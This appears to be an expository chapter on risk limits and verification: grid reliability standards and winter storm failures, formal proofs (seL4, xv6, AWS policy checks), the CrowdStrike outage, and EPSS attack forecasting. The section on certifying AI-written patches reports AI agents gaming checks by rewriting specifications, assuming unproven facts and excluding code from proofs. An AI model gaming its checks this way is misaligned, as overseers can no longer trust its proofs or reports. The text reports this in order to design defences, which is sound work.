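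An operator can't run a grid just by refusing actions, so it would have to pay for a safety margin. It could assume that all the plants with unknown settings might disconnect together, add up their output, and keep enough voltage control running to withstand the loss. By Rouco's figures, the gas units that ran on 30 April would have more than doubled the margin. Spain has since changed the minimum number of such units that run in Andalusia. The panel also recommended switching the reactors automatically and applying the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe, which would leave at least 15 kV between normal operation and the voltage at which plants may disconnect. These measures cost money every day, but they depend much less on knowing how each relay is set.

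## The one-day-in-ten-years standard for power shortages

Most of North America already plans its electricity supply to a numerical risk limit. Planners aim to have enough power stations that supply falls short of demand on no more than one day in ten years on average, or 0.1 days a year. According to EPRI's *Practices and Standards*, most regions have relied on this standard for many decades, and ESIG (2024) reports that it influences billions of dollars of investment.

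In a shortage, operators disconnect some customers so that the rest of the grid keeps running, which engineers call load shedding. The standard covers whether there is enough generation, not the faults and cascades that dynamic simulations try to reproduce. Spread evenly over ten years, it allows about a one-in-3,650 chance of a shortage each day. This limit is much looser than one in a million, but power companies have kept detailed records of plant failures for decades, so researchers can check the assumptions behind it.

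### Counting shortage days

A typical calculation works like this:

1. For each power station, use about five years of records to find its forced outage rate, the share of the time it was unexpectedly out of service.
2. Pick a year of past weather, and work out hourly demand and wind and solar output for that weather.
3. Draw random numbers to decide which power stations are working.
4. Count the day as a shortage day if supply is below demand at any point.
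5. Repeat for many simulated years, and divide the number of shortage days by the number of years.

Simulating a thousand years on a grid that just meets the standard produces about 100 shortage days, enough to estimate the average number per year to within roughly 10 per cent. Simulating more years makes the estimate more precise, but weather records cover only a few decades, so the same storms recur in the simulations.

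The count doesn't reflect how long a shortage lasts. NERC (2021) compares it to counting days of rain, where one hour of rain and twelve hours both count as one day. Some planners instead read the standard as 24 hours in ten years, but EPRI's *Resource Adequacy* warns against converting one limit into the other. If shortages typically last four hours, the 24-hour version allows six times as many. *Beyond expected values* points out that both versions record only whether the system is dropping load, not how much.

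Some operators calculate the probabilities directly instead of sampling. Apt, Murphy and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Electric Power Generator Reliability and Natural Gas Reliability* with three plants that are out of service 10, 20 and 5 per cent of the time. The chance that all three are working is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68 per cent. Multiplying like this is correct only if the plants fail independently.

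### Ten plants and a cold snap

Suppose a small grid has ten plants of 100 MW, each out of service 5 per cent of the time. Demand is 700 MW on 100 winter days and low enough to ignore for the rest of the year. A shortage then requires at least four plants to be out at once. If they fail independently, the probability of that is

1 − Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00103,

where the sum runs over *k* = 0 to 3 and C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* plants out of ten. Over 100 days this gives 0.10 shortage days a year, so the grid just about meets the standard.

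Now suppose that five of those days are bitterly cold, and that each plant is out 24 per cent of the time on them and 4 per cent of the time on the other 95. Each plant is still out 5 per cent of the time on average over the winter, so a planner who looks only at averages would not notice the difference.

| Assumption | Outage rate, 95 ordinary days | Outage rate, 5 coldest days | Shortage days a year |
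|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Shared cold-weather cause | 4% | 24% | 1.05 |
| Same, with demand of 800 MW on the coldest days | 4% | 24% | 2.3 |

The shared cause makes shortages ten times as frequent. Nearly all of them fall on the five cold days, when the chance of a shortage is 20 per cent. Meeting the standard again at 700 MW would take 13 plants instead of ten. The 24 per cent figure is plausible, because 22 per cent of the capacity in PJM, the largest US electricity market, was unavailable on 7 January 2014.

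### Texas, February 2021

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, power stations across Texas failed as an arctic front moved in. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), operators at one point had nine minutes to stop another 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. They prevented this by deliberately cutting power to customers, known as load shedding, which peaked at 20,000 MW and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

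Across Texas and the neighbouring states, frozen equipment caused 44 per cent of the generator failures and fuel problems caused 31 per cent, mostly because gas supplies had fallen. About four-fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the plant's stated design minimum. The load shedding also cut power to gas wells and processing sites, which further reduced the fuel available to power stations.

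ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, published a seasonal assessment before the winter. It shows which conditions planners thought possible, though it isn't a calculation of shortage days.

| | Expected | Worst value considered | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 57,699 MW | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate without cuts) |
| Generation out of service | 8,616 MW | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW (average over two days) |
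| Wind output | 7,070 MW | 1,791 MW | 3,100 MW (average over three days) |

ERCOT had described the 13,953 MW as the 95th percentile of outages. Actual outages were about two and a half times as large, though that total includes wind farms, which the forecast treated separately.

The assessment's most extreme scenario combined high demand with high outages and left 1,352 MW to spare. Low wind appeared only in a separate scenario. Combining all three using ERCOT's own figures gives a deficit of 3,927 MW, and these conditions tend to occur together in a winter storm.

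Forecasts of extreme demand were also weak elsewhere. SPP, the operator to the north, added 5 per cent to its normal forecast. MISO, which covers much of the central US, used 30 years of summer peaks to estimate how far winter demand might exceed its forecast, although electric heating makes winter peaks in the South vary much more than summer peaks.

Texas had looked well supplied. Its reserve margin, the amount by which expected supply exceeds expected peak demand, was 49.8 per cent, against a reference level of 13.8 per cent. That calculation assumed that gas plants without guaranteed fuel deliveries could run at full capacity.

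### The eastern states, December 2022

Twenty-two months later, Winter Storm Elliott caused larger losses of generation on the eastern US grid. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) found that 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst moment. Including plants already out of service, the total was 127,000 MW, or 18 per cent of the resources expected for that winter. The actual loss was 32,500 MW greater than in NERC's worst case, which had combined low generation, low wind and gas shortages.

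Temperatures during Elliott were mostly 15 to 30°F below normal lows, compared with 40 to 50°F below in the 2021 storm. But Elliott was about 2,000 miles wide, so it hit many more power stations at once. Mechanical and electrical faults caused 41 per cent of the failures, freezing 31 per cent and fuel problems 24 per cent. The mechanical and electrical faults became more common as temperatures fell.

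The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies about 10 million people, had allowed for 2,800 MW of unplanned outages. By 10:30 a.m. on 23 December it had lost more than 6,000 MW. It had arranged emergency power from its neighbours, but a transmission limit forced PJM to reduce its share, and by the next morning most of TVA's neighbours were also short of power. Imports can fail for the same reason as power stations, so a model that treats them as an independent backup will overstate their value.

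Several operators in the south-east together shed more than 5,400 MW of load at different times, the most in the eastern grid's history. A FERC commissioner quoted by Utility Dive pointed out that NERC's winter assessment had rated two of the affected regions, TVA and Duke Energy, as low risk at most.

### Testing independence on real failures

Murphy, Apt and colleagues (2018) had shown before either storm that power stations don't fail independently. In *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America*, they used more than two million event records from about 8,000 generating units between 2012 and 2015. They cut each unit's history into blocks of time and shuffled the blocks separately for every unit, which kept each unit's own pattern of failures but removed any tendency for units to fail together. They did this 1,000 times and compared the results with what had really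 happened.

In six of eight regions, large simultaneous losses were more common than the shuffled histories could explain. In five regions, this held even after Murphy and colleagues removed the periods around Hurricane Sandy and the cold of January 2014. Texas was one of the regions where the effect was large enough to matter for the reliability standard. Four years of data were enough to reject the assumption that losses are independent, though not to estimate how often a once-in-a-generation storm occurs.

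In *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, Murphy, Sowell and Apt (2019) then built a replacement using 23 years of PJM data. In their model, each generating unit is either available or at least partly out of service. The probability that an available unit stays available for the next hour is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is a weighted sum of terms for temperature and demand, with weights fitted separately for each unit. A second equation covers recovery. Because nearby units have the same weather, their simulated failures tend to coincide.

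In 2016–18, years that Murphy and colleagues had not used for fitting, the new model tracked actual weekly outages much better than the standard method, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.11. But its largest underestimates came during the cold of January 2014, when gas plants ran out of fuel, and Hurricane Sandy, which damaged equipment. The model included neither fuel shortages nor storm damage, so it did worst in the kind of event that a limit on rare shortages is supposed to cover.

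Murphy, Lavin and Apt calculated in *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability* (2020) that allowing for the effect of temperature on generators raised the reserve margin PJM needed in 2018–19 from 15.9 to 22.9 per cent. PJM had bought 26.6 per cent, so its customers had more protection than the standard calculation required. More than 95 per cent of the shortage risk in the corrected model fell in July, when hot weather raises both demand and failures, but PJM's emergencies in 2014 and 2022 both came in winter.

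### How planners changed their methods

The usual extreme winter forecast is set at a level that actual demand should exceed about one year in ten. After 2021, FERC and NERC recommended planning for winters worse than that. They also wanted plant owners to tell operators how much capacity would be available in forecast cold, given their fuel contracts. Apt and colleagues had found that gas plants with guaranteed deliveries sometimes ran out of fuel along with plants without them, so a contract alone doesn't ensure that the capacity will be available.

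Some planners now include shared causes of outages in their simulations. Dison's *Resource Accreditation Considering Correlated Outages* gives the example of several units that depend on one transformer, and also includes outage rates that change with temperature. PJM goes further and credits each type of plant with the capacity it is expected to provide when shortages are most likely, including in winter storms. For the year beginning in June 2025, it counted a gas turbine without backup fuel at 62 per cent of its rated capacity.

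These changes correct a structural error, but they still rely on data from a few severe storms. A plant that has added insulation since those storms may do better in the next one than its record suggests.

### Data centres and the demand forecast

Power stations take years to build, so the calculation also needs a forecast of demand several years ahead. Suppose a 100 MW data centre that nobody planned for joins the ten-plant grid, raising demand to 800 MW. Losing three plants is now enough to cause a shortage, and the expected number of shortage days rises from 0.10 to 1.15 a year, even if failures are independent. A 14 per cent error in the demand forecast adds about as many shortage days as the hidden cold-weather cause.

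In its 2024 long-term assessment, NERC forecast that summer peak demand across its area would grow by 132,000 MW over ten years. It raised this to 224,000 MW in its 2025 assessment, mainly because of data centres. Actual growth could be lower, since developers sometimes propose the same project in several places and build it in only one, or not at all. Better outage records or more simulated years won't reduce this scenario uncertainty.

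PJM's December 2025 capacity auction, for the year beginning in June 2027, secured 6,623 MW less than its reliability requirement. Unless PJM finds more capacity or demand turns out lower than forecast, the region will enter that year with too little planned supply to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard.

Operators could avoid some of this uncertainty by connecting new data centres only if the centres agree to switch to their own backup supply during a shortage. The forecast of how many will be built would then matter much less, provided they do switch when asked.

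### Could the limit be tighter?

Counting shortages is a very slow way to test the standard. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 30 years without a shortage to show with 95 per cent confidence that they happen less than once a decade, and by then most of the power stations would be different. Two or more shortages in a decade is weak evidence that the standard isn't being met, because about a quarter of decades would have that many even if shortages occurred at random once every ten years on average. A three-day emergency like the one in Texas would meet the limit exactly if it happened once every 30 years.

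The stronger evidence against the old calculation is that plants fail together and that actual outages far exceeded the planners' worst cases. So the standard, as planners traditionally applied it, guaranteed only enough spare capacity for ordinary, unrelated breakdowns.

A tighter limit would depend even more on the model. With independent failures, adding an eleventh plant to the ten-plant grid appears to reduce shortages from one day in ten years to one day in about 90. With the shared cold-weather cause, the eleven-plant grid would have a shortage day every two years. The 90-year figure would be wrong by a factor of about 45, compared with a factor of ten for the original claim.

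A model that includes temperature, fuel supply and imports could plausibly support the one-day-in-ten-years standard in a region with records as good as PJM's, if planners also add a margin for storms worse than any in the data. A standard of one day in a hundred years would be harder to support because it would require confidence that the model isn't missing another shared cause, and the best published correction still underestimated the two most informative events in its own data.

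The annual average is also the wrong number for approving a particular action. Suppose an AI system asks to take one of the ten plants out for a day of maintenance. At the average outage rate, this raises the chance of a shortage that day from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent, but on one of the five coldest days the actual increase is from 20 to 37 per cent. Weather forecasts gave several days' warning of both storms, so a verifier could at least refuse such requests when severe cold is expected.

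Protecting the plants from the cold may be more useful than refining the estimate. If insulation and heating cut the outage rate on the coldest days from 24 to 10 per cent, the original ten plants would again have only about 0.11 shortage days a year. Inspectors can check insulation before the winter, and every cold night tests it at hundreds of power stations. The federal standard that took effect in April 2023 required plant owners to have a cold-weather plan, but FERC and NERC noted that it didn't require any specific protection to be installed.

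## Proofs about software and network settings

The text of a program is also what the computer runs, so someone checking whether the program can crash can reason about the exact instructions the processor will execute. They don't have to estimate constants or wait for failures to accumulate. A model of a power station, by contrast, is separate from the station and can leave out a pipe that freezes.

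The Java search routine whose bug went unnoticed for nine years shows how such a proof works. To find the middle of the part of a list between positions low and high, the routine calculated

mid = (low + high) / 2.

A sensible specification is that mid always lies between low and high. This is easy to prove with ordinary whole numbers, because the average of two numbers always lies between them. But Java stores these positions in 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.4 billion, the sum wraps round to about −1.7 billion and mid is negative. A proof that uses the real rules of 32-bit arithmetic fails at this step, so the programmer can see where the bug is. The corrected formula, low + (high − low)/2, never exceeds high, so the proof succeeds for all of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of positions.

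The rules for what each instruction does are still a world model. But unlike the pancreas, a processor is designed to follow its model. In the earlier inequality, a proof of this kind reduces P(harm | valid) to zero, leaving only P(invalid), the chance that the rules or the specification are wrong.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls memory and access to devices for every other program, so one bug in it can undo all the other protections on a computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that a small kernel written in C is correct. They described in formal logic what each kernel operation should do, then proved that, from any state the kernel can reach, the C code does only what this description allows.

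According to *The HACMS program* by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), the proof rules out whole classes of bugs that attackers commonly exploit, such as writing past the end of a memory area. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and took two person-years to design and write. The proof has about 480,000 lines and took another 11 person-years, plus nine to improve the proof tools.

Later proofs showed that seL4 enforces access rights and, if configured to do so, stops programs from learning one another's secrets. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains many of these proofs, completed the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. On some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

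The project publishes the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The processor behaves as its formal model predicts, including its caches.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
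- For secrecy, information leaks only through channels that the hardware model contains. The project knows this to be false, because the model leaves out timing.

This is a much better position than a grid planner's, who can't list everything a grid model leaves out. A reviewer can read 340 lines of assembly in a few days. The assumption about the processor is harder to check, because a modern processor is far more complicated than the kernel.

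### Attacking a verified helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested whether proofs like these keep out real attackers. Its HACMS programme gave professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles, including a small quadcopter, and the vehicles' documentation and source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

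Researchers then rebuilt the software. In the second phase they also adapted the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. They used seL4 to divide its mission computer into two partitions. One ran the verified code that mattered for security, including communication with the ground, while the other ran Linux, an unverified operating system.

This time the hackers started with full control of the Linux partition, as if they had already broken into it. In six weeks they failed to escape the partition, disrupt either aircraft, or break in remotely. During one quadcopter flight they destroyed the camera software in the partition, and the aircraft kept flying normally.

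This is weak statistical evidence. If the two phases count as independent attempts, the result is consistent with such teams succeeding up to 78 per cent of the time, by the exact equation behind the 3/*n* rule. The result is convincing mainly because the proof explains it and because the same kind of team had succeeded against every vehicle before the changes. It also covers only attacks made without touching the aircraft, and Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct.

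In the third phase, researchers added a small verified program that keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area, whatever the other software does. This is the kind of runtime monitor that guaranteed safe AI calls for. An AI pilot could run in the unverified partition, and showing that it can't overwrite the monitor wouldn't require proving anything about its neural network.

### A small access policy as a formula

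Many damaging mistakes are in settings rather than programs, such as a rule that opens a private database to everyone. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage, lets customers write rules for who can use what. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a tool that translates these rules into logic and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.

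A simplified policy based on one in *Stratified abstraction of access control policies* by Backes et al. has three rules:

1. Allow requests from network A or network B.
2. Allow requests from organisation 2.
3. Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

A denial overrides any permission. If *n* is the network and *g* the organisation, the policy accepts a request exactly when

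(*n* = A or *n* = B or *g* = 2) and not (*n* = B and *g* ≠ 1).

To check that only organisation 1 can get in through network B, the solver looks for a request that the policy accepts with *n* = B and *g* ≠ 1. The second half of the formula excludes every such request, so the solver reports that none exists, which proves the claim for every possible request. The owner may also believe that other organisations can get in only through network A. When the solver checks this, it finds a counterexample in which organisation 2 gets in through some network C.

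Suppose organisation 2 complains that it can't use network B, and an AI system proposes deleting rule 3. The solver looks for requests that the new policy accepts and the old one rejects. It might return a request from organisation 7 through network B, because deleting the rule would admit every organisation. The AI system could instead add organisation 2 to the exception in rule 3. The solver can then prove that the only newly accepted requests come from organisation 2 through network B, and the owner can approve the change.

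The formula has to treat unusual requests exactly as Amazon's servers do, including a request with no organisation attached. Amazon wrote both the rules and the server software that applies them, so it can check this more easily than an outsider could. Defining the harm, in this case public access, is harder. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS needed a precise definition before Zelkova could check for it. AWS counts a policy as public if it lets in anyone beyond a small number of trusted accounts, networks or users. If every address in a large office counted separately, an ordinary policy could look public.

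### Where a packet can go

Amazon's Tiros answers similar questions about networks. *Reachability analysis for AWS based networks* by Backes et al. explains that Tiros translates the meaning of AWS network settings into logic, then uses existing theorem provers to look for forbidden connections. *One-click formal methods* reports that AWS's tools for checking access rules and networks run millions of times a day.

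Batfish, an open-source tool, uses the configuration files of routers and firewalls to predict where packets will go. It has to imitate software from several manufacturers, so its model can differ from a real router in ways users don't notice.

A firewall change could go through the same check as the access policy. Suppose the internet can reach a company's web server, and the web server can reach the company's database, but the internet can't reach the database directly. If an AI system proposes a rule that opens a direct route, the tool finds the route and the company rejects the rule. The plans of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme also include a verified firewall.

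The check can prove that no packet travels directly from the internet to the database. An attacker who takes over the web server can still send requests to the database from there, and the probability of that depends on how attackers behave, so the check can't show that the database is safe.

### Certifying an AI-written patch

Developers usually judge a repair to a program by testing it. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, asked three AI coding agents to repair known vulnerabilities. Each repair had to stop every known attack on the flaw and pass the program's ordinary tests, and 86 to 87 per cent of attempts succeeded, at a cost of about $0.89 to $1.43 each. However, a repair can pass all these tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

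To certify a patch by proof instead, an organisation could proceed as follows:

1. Write the property that the program must have, and store it where the AI system can't edit it.
2. Let the AI system submit the patched program with a proof that it has this property.
3. Have a small, trusted program check every step of the proof, list any assumptions it relies on, and confirm that it concerns the exact bytes to be installed.
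4. Install those bytes and nothing else.

The first step matters because an AI system trying to finish a proof may change what has to be proved. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Early in the project, agents sometimes rewrote a function's specification to make the proof easier, so the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, caught an agent telling the proof tool to assume facts the agent had failed to prove. After he banned this, the agent began excluding parts of the code from the proof.

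A system that searches for any patch the checker accepts will find the checker's weak points, which is a version of the optimizer's curse. A sound proof checker removes most of these weak points, but every attempt can still exploit a weakness in the specification.

Patches also make old proofs obsolete, just as new software in a solar plant does to its grid model. Even a small edit to xv6 moved addresses throughout the compiled program. Agents repaired the proofs in a median of 35 minutes for the 25 updates that the researchers could time. The slowest repair took 12 hours because the specification also had to change. An organisation could therefore require a new proof before installing any update, though a half-hour delay is long during an attack.

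### What AI-written proofs cost

Until recently, few organisations could afford such proofs. In 2025, Rango, an AI system for writing proofs, proved about a third of roughly 10,400 theorems from existing projects, but barely one in eight from a library about formal languages. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave the same library to Claude Opus 4.7, which proved all 318 theorems. It also proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a logic for programs that do several things at once. People had already proved those, so the model may have learned from their work, but it also proved 72 theorems that nobody had proved in the same proof language.

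| Project | Property proved | Human effort | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, proved by hand | C code matches its full specification | 11 person-years for the proof | None |
| xv6 (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | Compiled kernel keeps its safety rules | Two researchers for 102 days | Under $3,000 in subscriptions |
| Three security programs (Philipp) | No run-time errors | About 16 hours of supervision | €150 |
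| Iris core (Kan and colleagues) | 4,257 theorems about the logic | Starting the program | About 380 hours of model time |

The rows are not equivalent. Proving that a program has no run-time errors is much easier than proving that it does the right thing. The xv6 proof doesn't cover secrecy, and the two xv6 researchers are experts who wrote about 160,000 words of instructions to the agents.

Subscription prices probably understate the cost of the computing too. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4 with an earlier AI prover would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million at pay-per-use prices. That is still less than 11 years of a specialist's time would cost.

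Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries that people already rely on, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Developers had been testing these libraries with random inputs, but Claude proved that the tested parts can't crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), but a program checks them, so nobody has to read them.

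These proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, while most laptops and servers use x86 or Arm. Someone who installs the same library on one of those laptops gets different machine code, which the proof doesn't cover. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes the first steps towards similar proofs for x86, with a proof that covers a complete run of one program.

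### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. Philipp's agent wrote a version of SSH, a program for secure remote login, that put two values in the wrong order when calculating encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because none of the specifications covered the order. Philipp found the mistake only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a widely used, independently written version.

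A theorem can also be true for a trivial reason. The xv6 project had a theorem that files survive a power failure, but the theorem assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. The agents had noted this assumption in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. The researchers learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked whether everything was finished.

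The finished xv6 theorem also has acknowledged limits. It specifies what the system may print after a user types a command, but a system that never prints anything would satisfy it. For a teaching system, starting it and seeing that it prints is enough to rule this out. But a grid controller that does nothing while the voltage rises would be certified under a specification that only forbids harmful commands.

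Testing against independent software, as Philipp did, is a good defence against errors in a specification. This is validation in the ordinary sense, and a computer can run millions of tests overnight, so the 3/*n* rule is much less of an obstacle than it is for blackouts. But the tests have to check for the right thing.

### Processor flaws and cryptographic assumptions

Spectre, a processor flaw that researchers made public in January 2018, is an example of something that ordinary tests don't look for. Consider this instruction:

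if *i* < length, then read table[64 × data[*i*]].

It is easy to prove that the program never uses an item beyond the end of the data. But before the comparison finishes, a fast processor predicts that *i* is small enough, reads the item, and uses it to fetch an entry from the table. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, so the program's output still matches the proof. But the fetched entry stays in the cache, which makes later reads of it faster. An attacker who times such reads can work out which entry was fetched, and so learn the secret item.

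Most fast processors had worked this way for about two decades. Billions of tests comparing their outputs with the model's would have passed, because the outputs were right. This is structural error, and seL4's developers are right to list timing among the things their secrecy proof doesn't cover.

Other errors in hardware models are easier to find. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the official RISC-V model allowed one processor core to restore a memory permission that another had just removed, and the model's maintainers agreed this was a mistake. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar case. In 2011, researchers who tested C compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs. A few were in an unverified part of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, and in its hardware model.

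Proofs can also cover hardware. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing AI agents for five weeks to produce a chain of checked proofs from an application down to the design of a RISC-V processor, and the design then went to a factory. The proofs rule out errors in the processor's logic, but a manufactured chip can still have physical faults.

Cryptographic software also relies on mathematical assumptions. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote over three million lines of proof about the core protections of the messaging app Signal. Proofs that an encryption method is secure normally assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. If somebody found a fast solution, the proof would still be correct, but it would no longer show that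 the encryption is secure.

The complexity theory results that AI found in 2026 don't seem to have weakened the assumptions behind everyday encryption. They mostly concern how running times grow as problems become very large, while an attacker needs a method that is fast for the key lengths in use. But AI systems have found serious flaws in cryptographic code. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a missing check in one library that let an attacker forge a mathematical proof. The developers fixed the library by adding the check, without changing the underlying mathematics.

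### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its protective software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. It contained only data specifying what the installed program should look for, not new program code. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed.

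CrowdStrike's Content Validator, a program that checked each update before release, passed the July update. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the validator was built on the assumption that the installed program had 21 pieces of information to compare with the update's rules, when it had only 20. Earlier updates had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never needed to read it. The July update required a specific value, so the program tried to read a 21st item, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

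The validator therefore relied on a wrong model of a program that the same company had written. The earlier updates were poor evidence that this one was safe, because none of them had tested the 21st item. A better check was mathematically possible. Anyone trying to prove that the installed program reads only the items it receives, whatever the update contains, would have failed at the 21st item and found the bug. A proof about the validator alone could have succeeded without revealing the bug.

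A simple check in the program that refused to read past the 20th item would have prevented the crash without any proof. Testing on one computer with an update that used the 21st item would also have prevented it.

Identical software also makes failures happen together. Every computer that received the update had the same fault, so the failures were even more closely linked than those of power stations in a cold snap. About 99 per cent of the affected software was running again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), but many machines had to be repaired by hand before they could restart properly.

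If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 per cent of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release there. Every security update that an AI system proposes could likewise be required to start with a small release, and to have a proof where one is available. The other 99 per cent of computers would go without the new protection for perhaps an hour, which is acceptable unless the attack is already spreading.

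## Estimating the probability of a cyberattack

To limit its risk of a data breach, a company needs to know how likely an attack is, and no proof about its software supplies that number. For a given route into its network,

P(breach) = P(attack) × P(success | attack).

A proof that holds against any attacker can reduce the chance of a successful attack to zero for one route, such as a direct connection from the internet to a database. Most companies also have routes that no proof covers, such as an unpatched web server. If half of all attacks on that server would succeed, the monthly risk is 5 per cent when attackers target one such company in ten each month, but 0.05 per cent when they target one in a thousand.

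### How EPSS predicts exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a widely used forecast of attacks. Every day it gives each published software flaw a probability that somebody will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores for free. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) described the first version in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*. That version made forecasts a year ahead, which security teams found impractical because they usually decide only what to patch in the next round, so the second version switched to 30 days.

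*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) explains how the third version works. Four organisations supplied records from sensors that detect attacks on networks around the world. Over six and a half years, the sensors recorded attacks on 12,243 flaws, or 6.4 per cent of the 192,035 published by the end of 2022. The model uses 1,477 variables to describe each flaw, including its age, the software's maker, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it.

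The model is a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts the flaws into groups with yes-or-no questions and assigns each group a correction that reduces the errors left by earlier trees. The developers trained the model on data up to 31 October 2022, scored every flaw as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the attacks recorded over the next 30 days. The test is fair because these attacks came after the training data.

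A team that patched every flaw scoring at least 0.36 would have patched 3.5 per cent of all published flaws. Attackers targeted 78.5 per cent of those flaws during the month (the precision), and the ones they targeted made up 67.8 per cent of all the flaws attacked (the recall).

The developers assessed calibration with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if an attack occurred and 0 if not. EPSS scored 0.0162, where zero is perfect. But low scores are easier to get when attacks are rare. The sensors recorded attacks on about 4 per cent of flaws that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4 per cent probability would have scored about 0.04. The developers also plotted predicted against observed frequencies and judged by eye that they matched closely. However, such a plot can't show whether a flaw with a score of 0.1 per cent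 really has a probability of 0.1 or 0.5 per cent, and that difference matters when applying a strict risk limit.

The fifth and latest version came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, which develops the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that this version scored 0.633 on a ranking measure on which a random order gets about 0.025 and a perfect one gets 1. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. The company also says it improved the calibration, but its announcement gives no precision, recall or calibration figures.

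A new version can reverse an approval overnight. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.04 to 0.71 per cent on the day of the release. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, a verifier would have let an AI system postpone patching the flaw on 14 June but not on 15 June, although attackers' behaviour had probably not changed.

### Ranking patches by score

Many companies instead rank patches with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage that could do. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares patching every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 with patching enough of the highest EPSS scores to reach the same recall, about 75 per cent. For a company with 10,000 flaws that resemble published flaws in general, its percentages give roughly these results for one month:

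| Rule | Flaws patched | Patched flaws that attackers target | Targeted flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 5,070 | 280 | 95 |
| Highest EPSS scores | 600 | 280 | 95 |

EPSS is worth using because it achieves the same result with about an eighth of the work. But the 95 missed flaws are 1 per cent of the 9,400 left unpatched, so an AI system couldn't justify postponing all of those patches under a limit of one in a thousand per flaw. It would have to postpone only the patches for the flaws with the lowest scores, and rely on those scores being accurate.

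Patching more flaws brings diminishing returns. In the 2023 test, patching the top 7.3 per cent of flaws raised recall, the share of targeted flaws that were patched, to 82 per cent. Patching the top 15 per cent raised it to 90 per cent, but still missed about 750 flaws that attackers targeted that month. A typical company would struggle to patch more than that, since the median company in one survey fixed 15.5 per cent of its open flaws each month.

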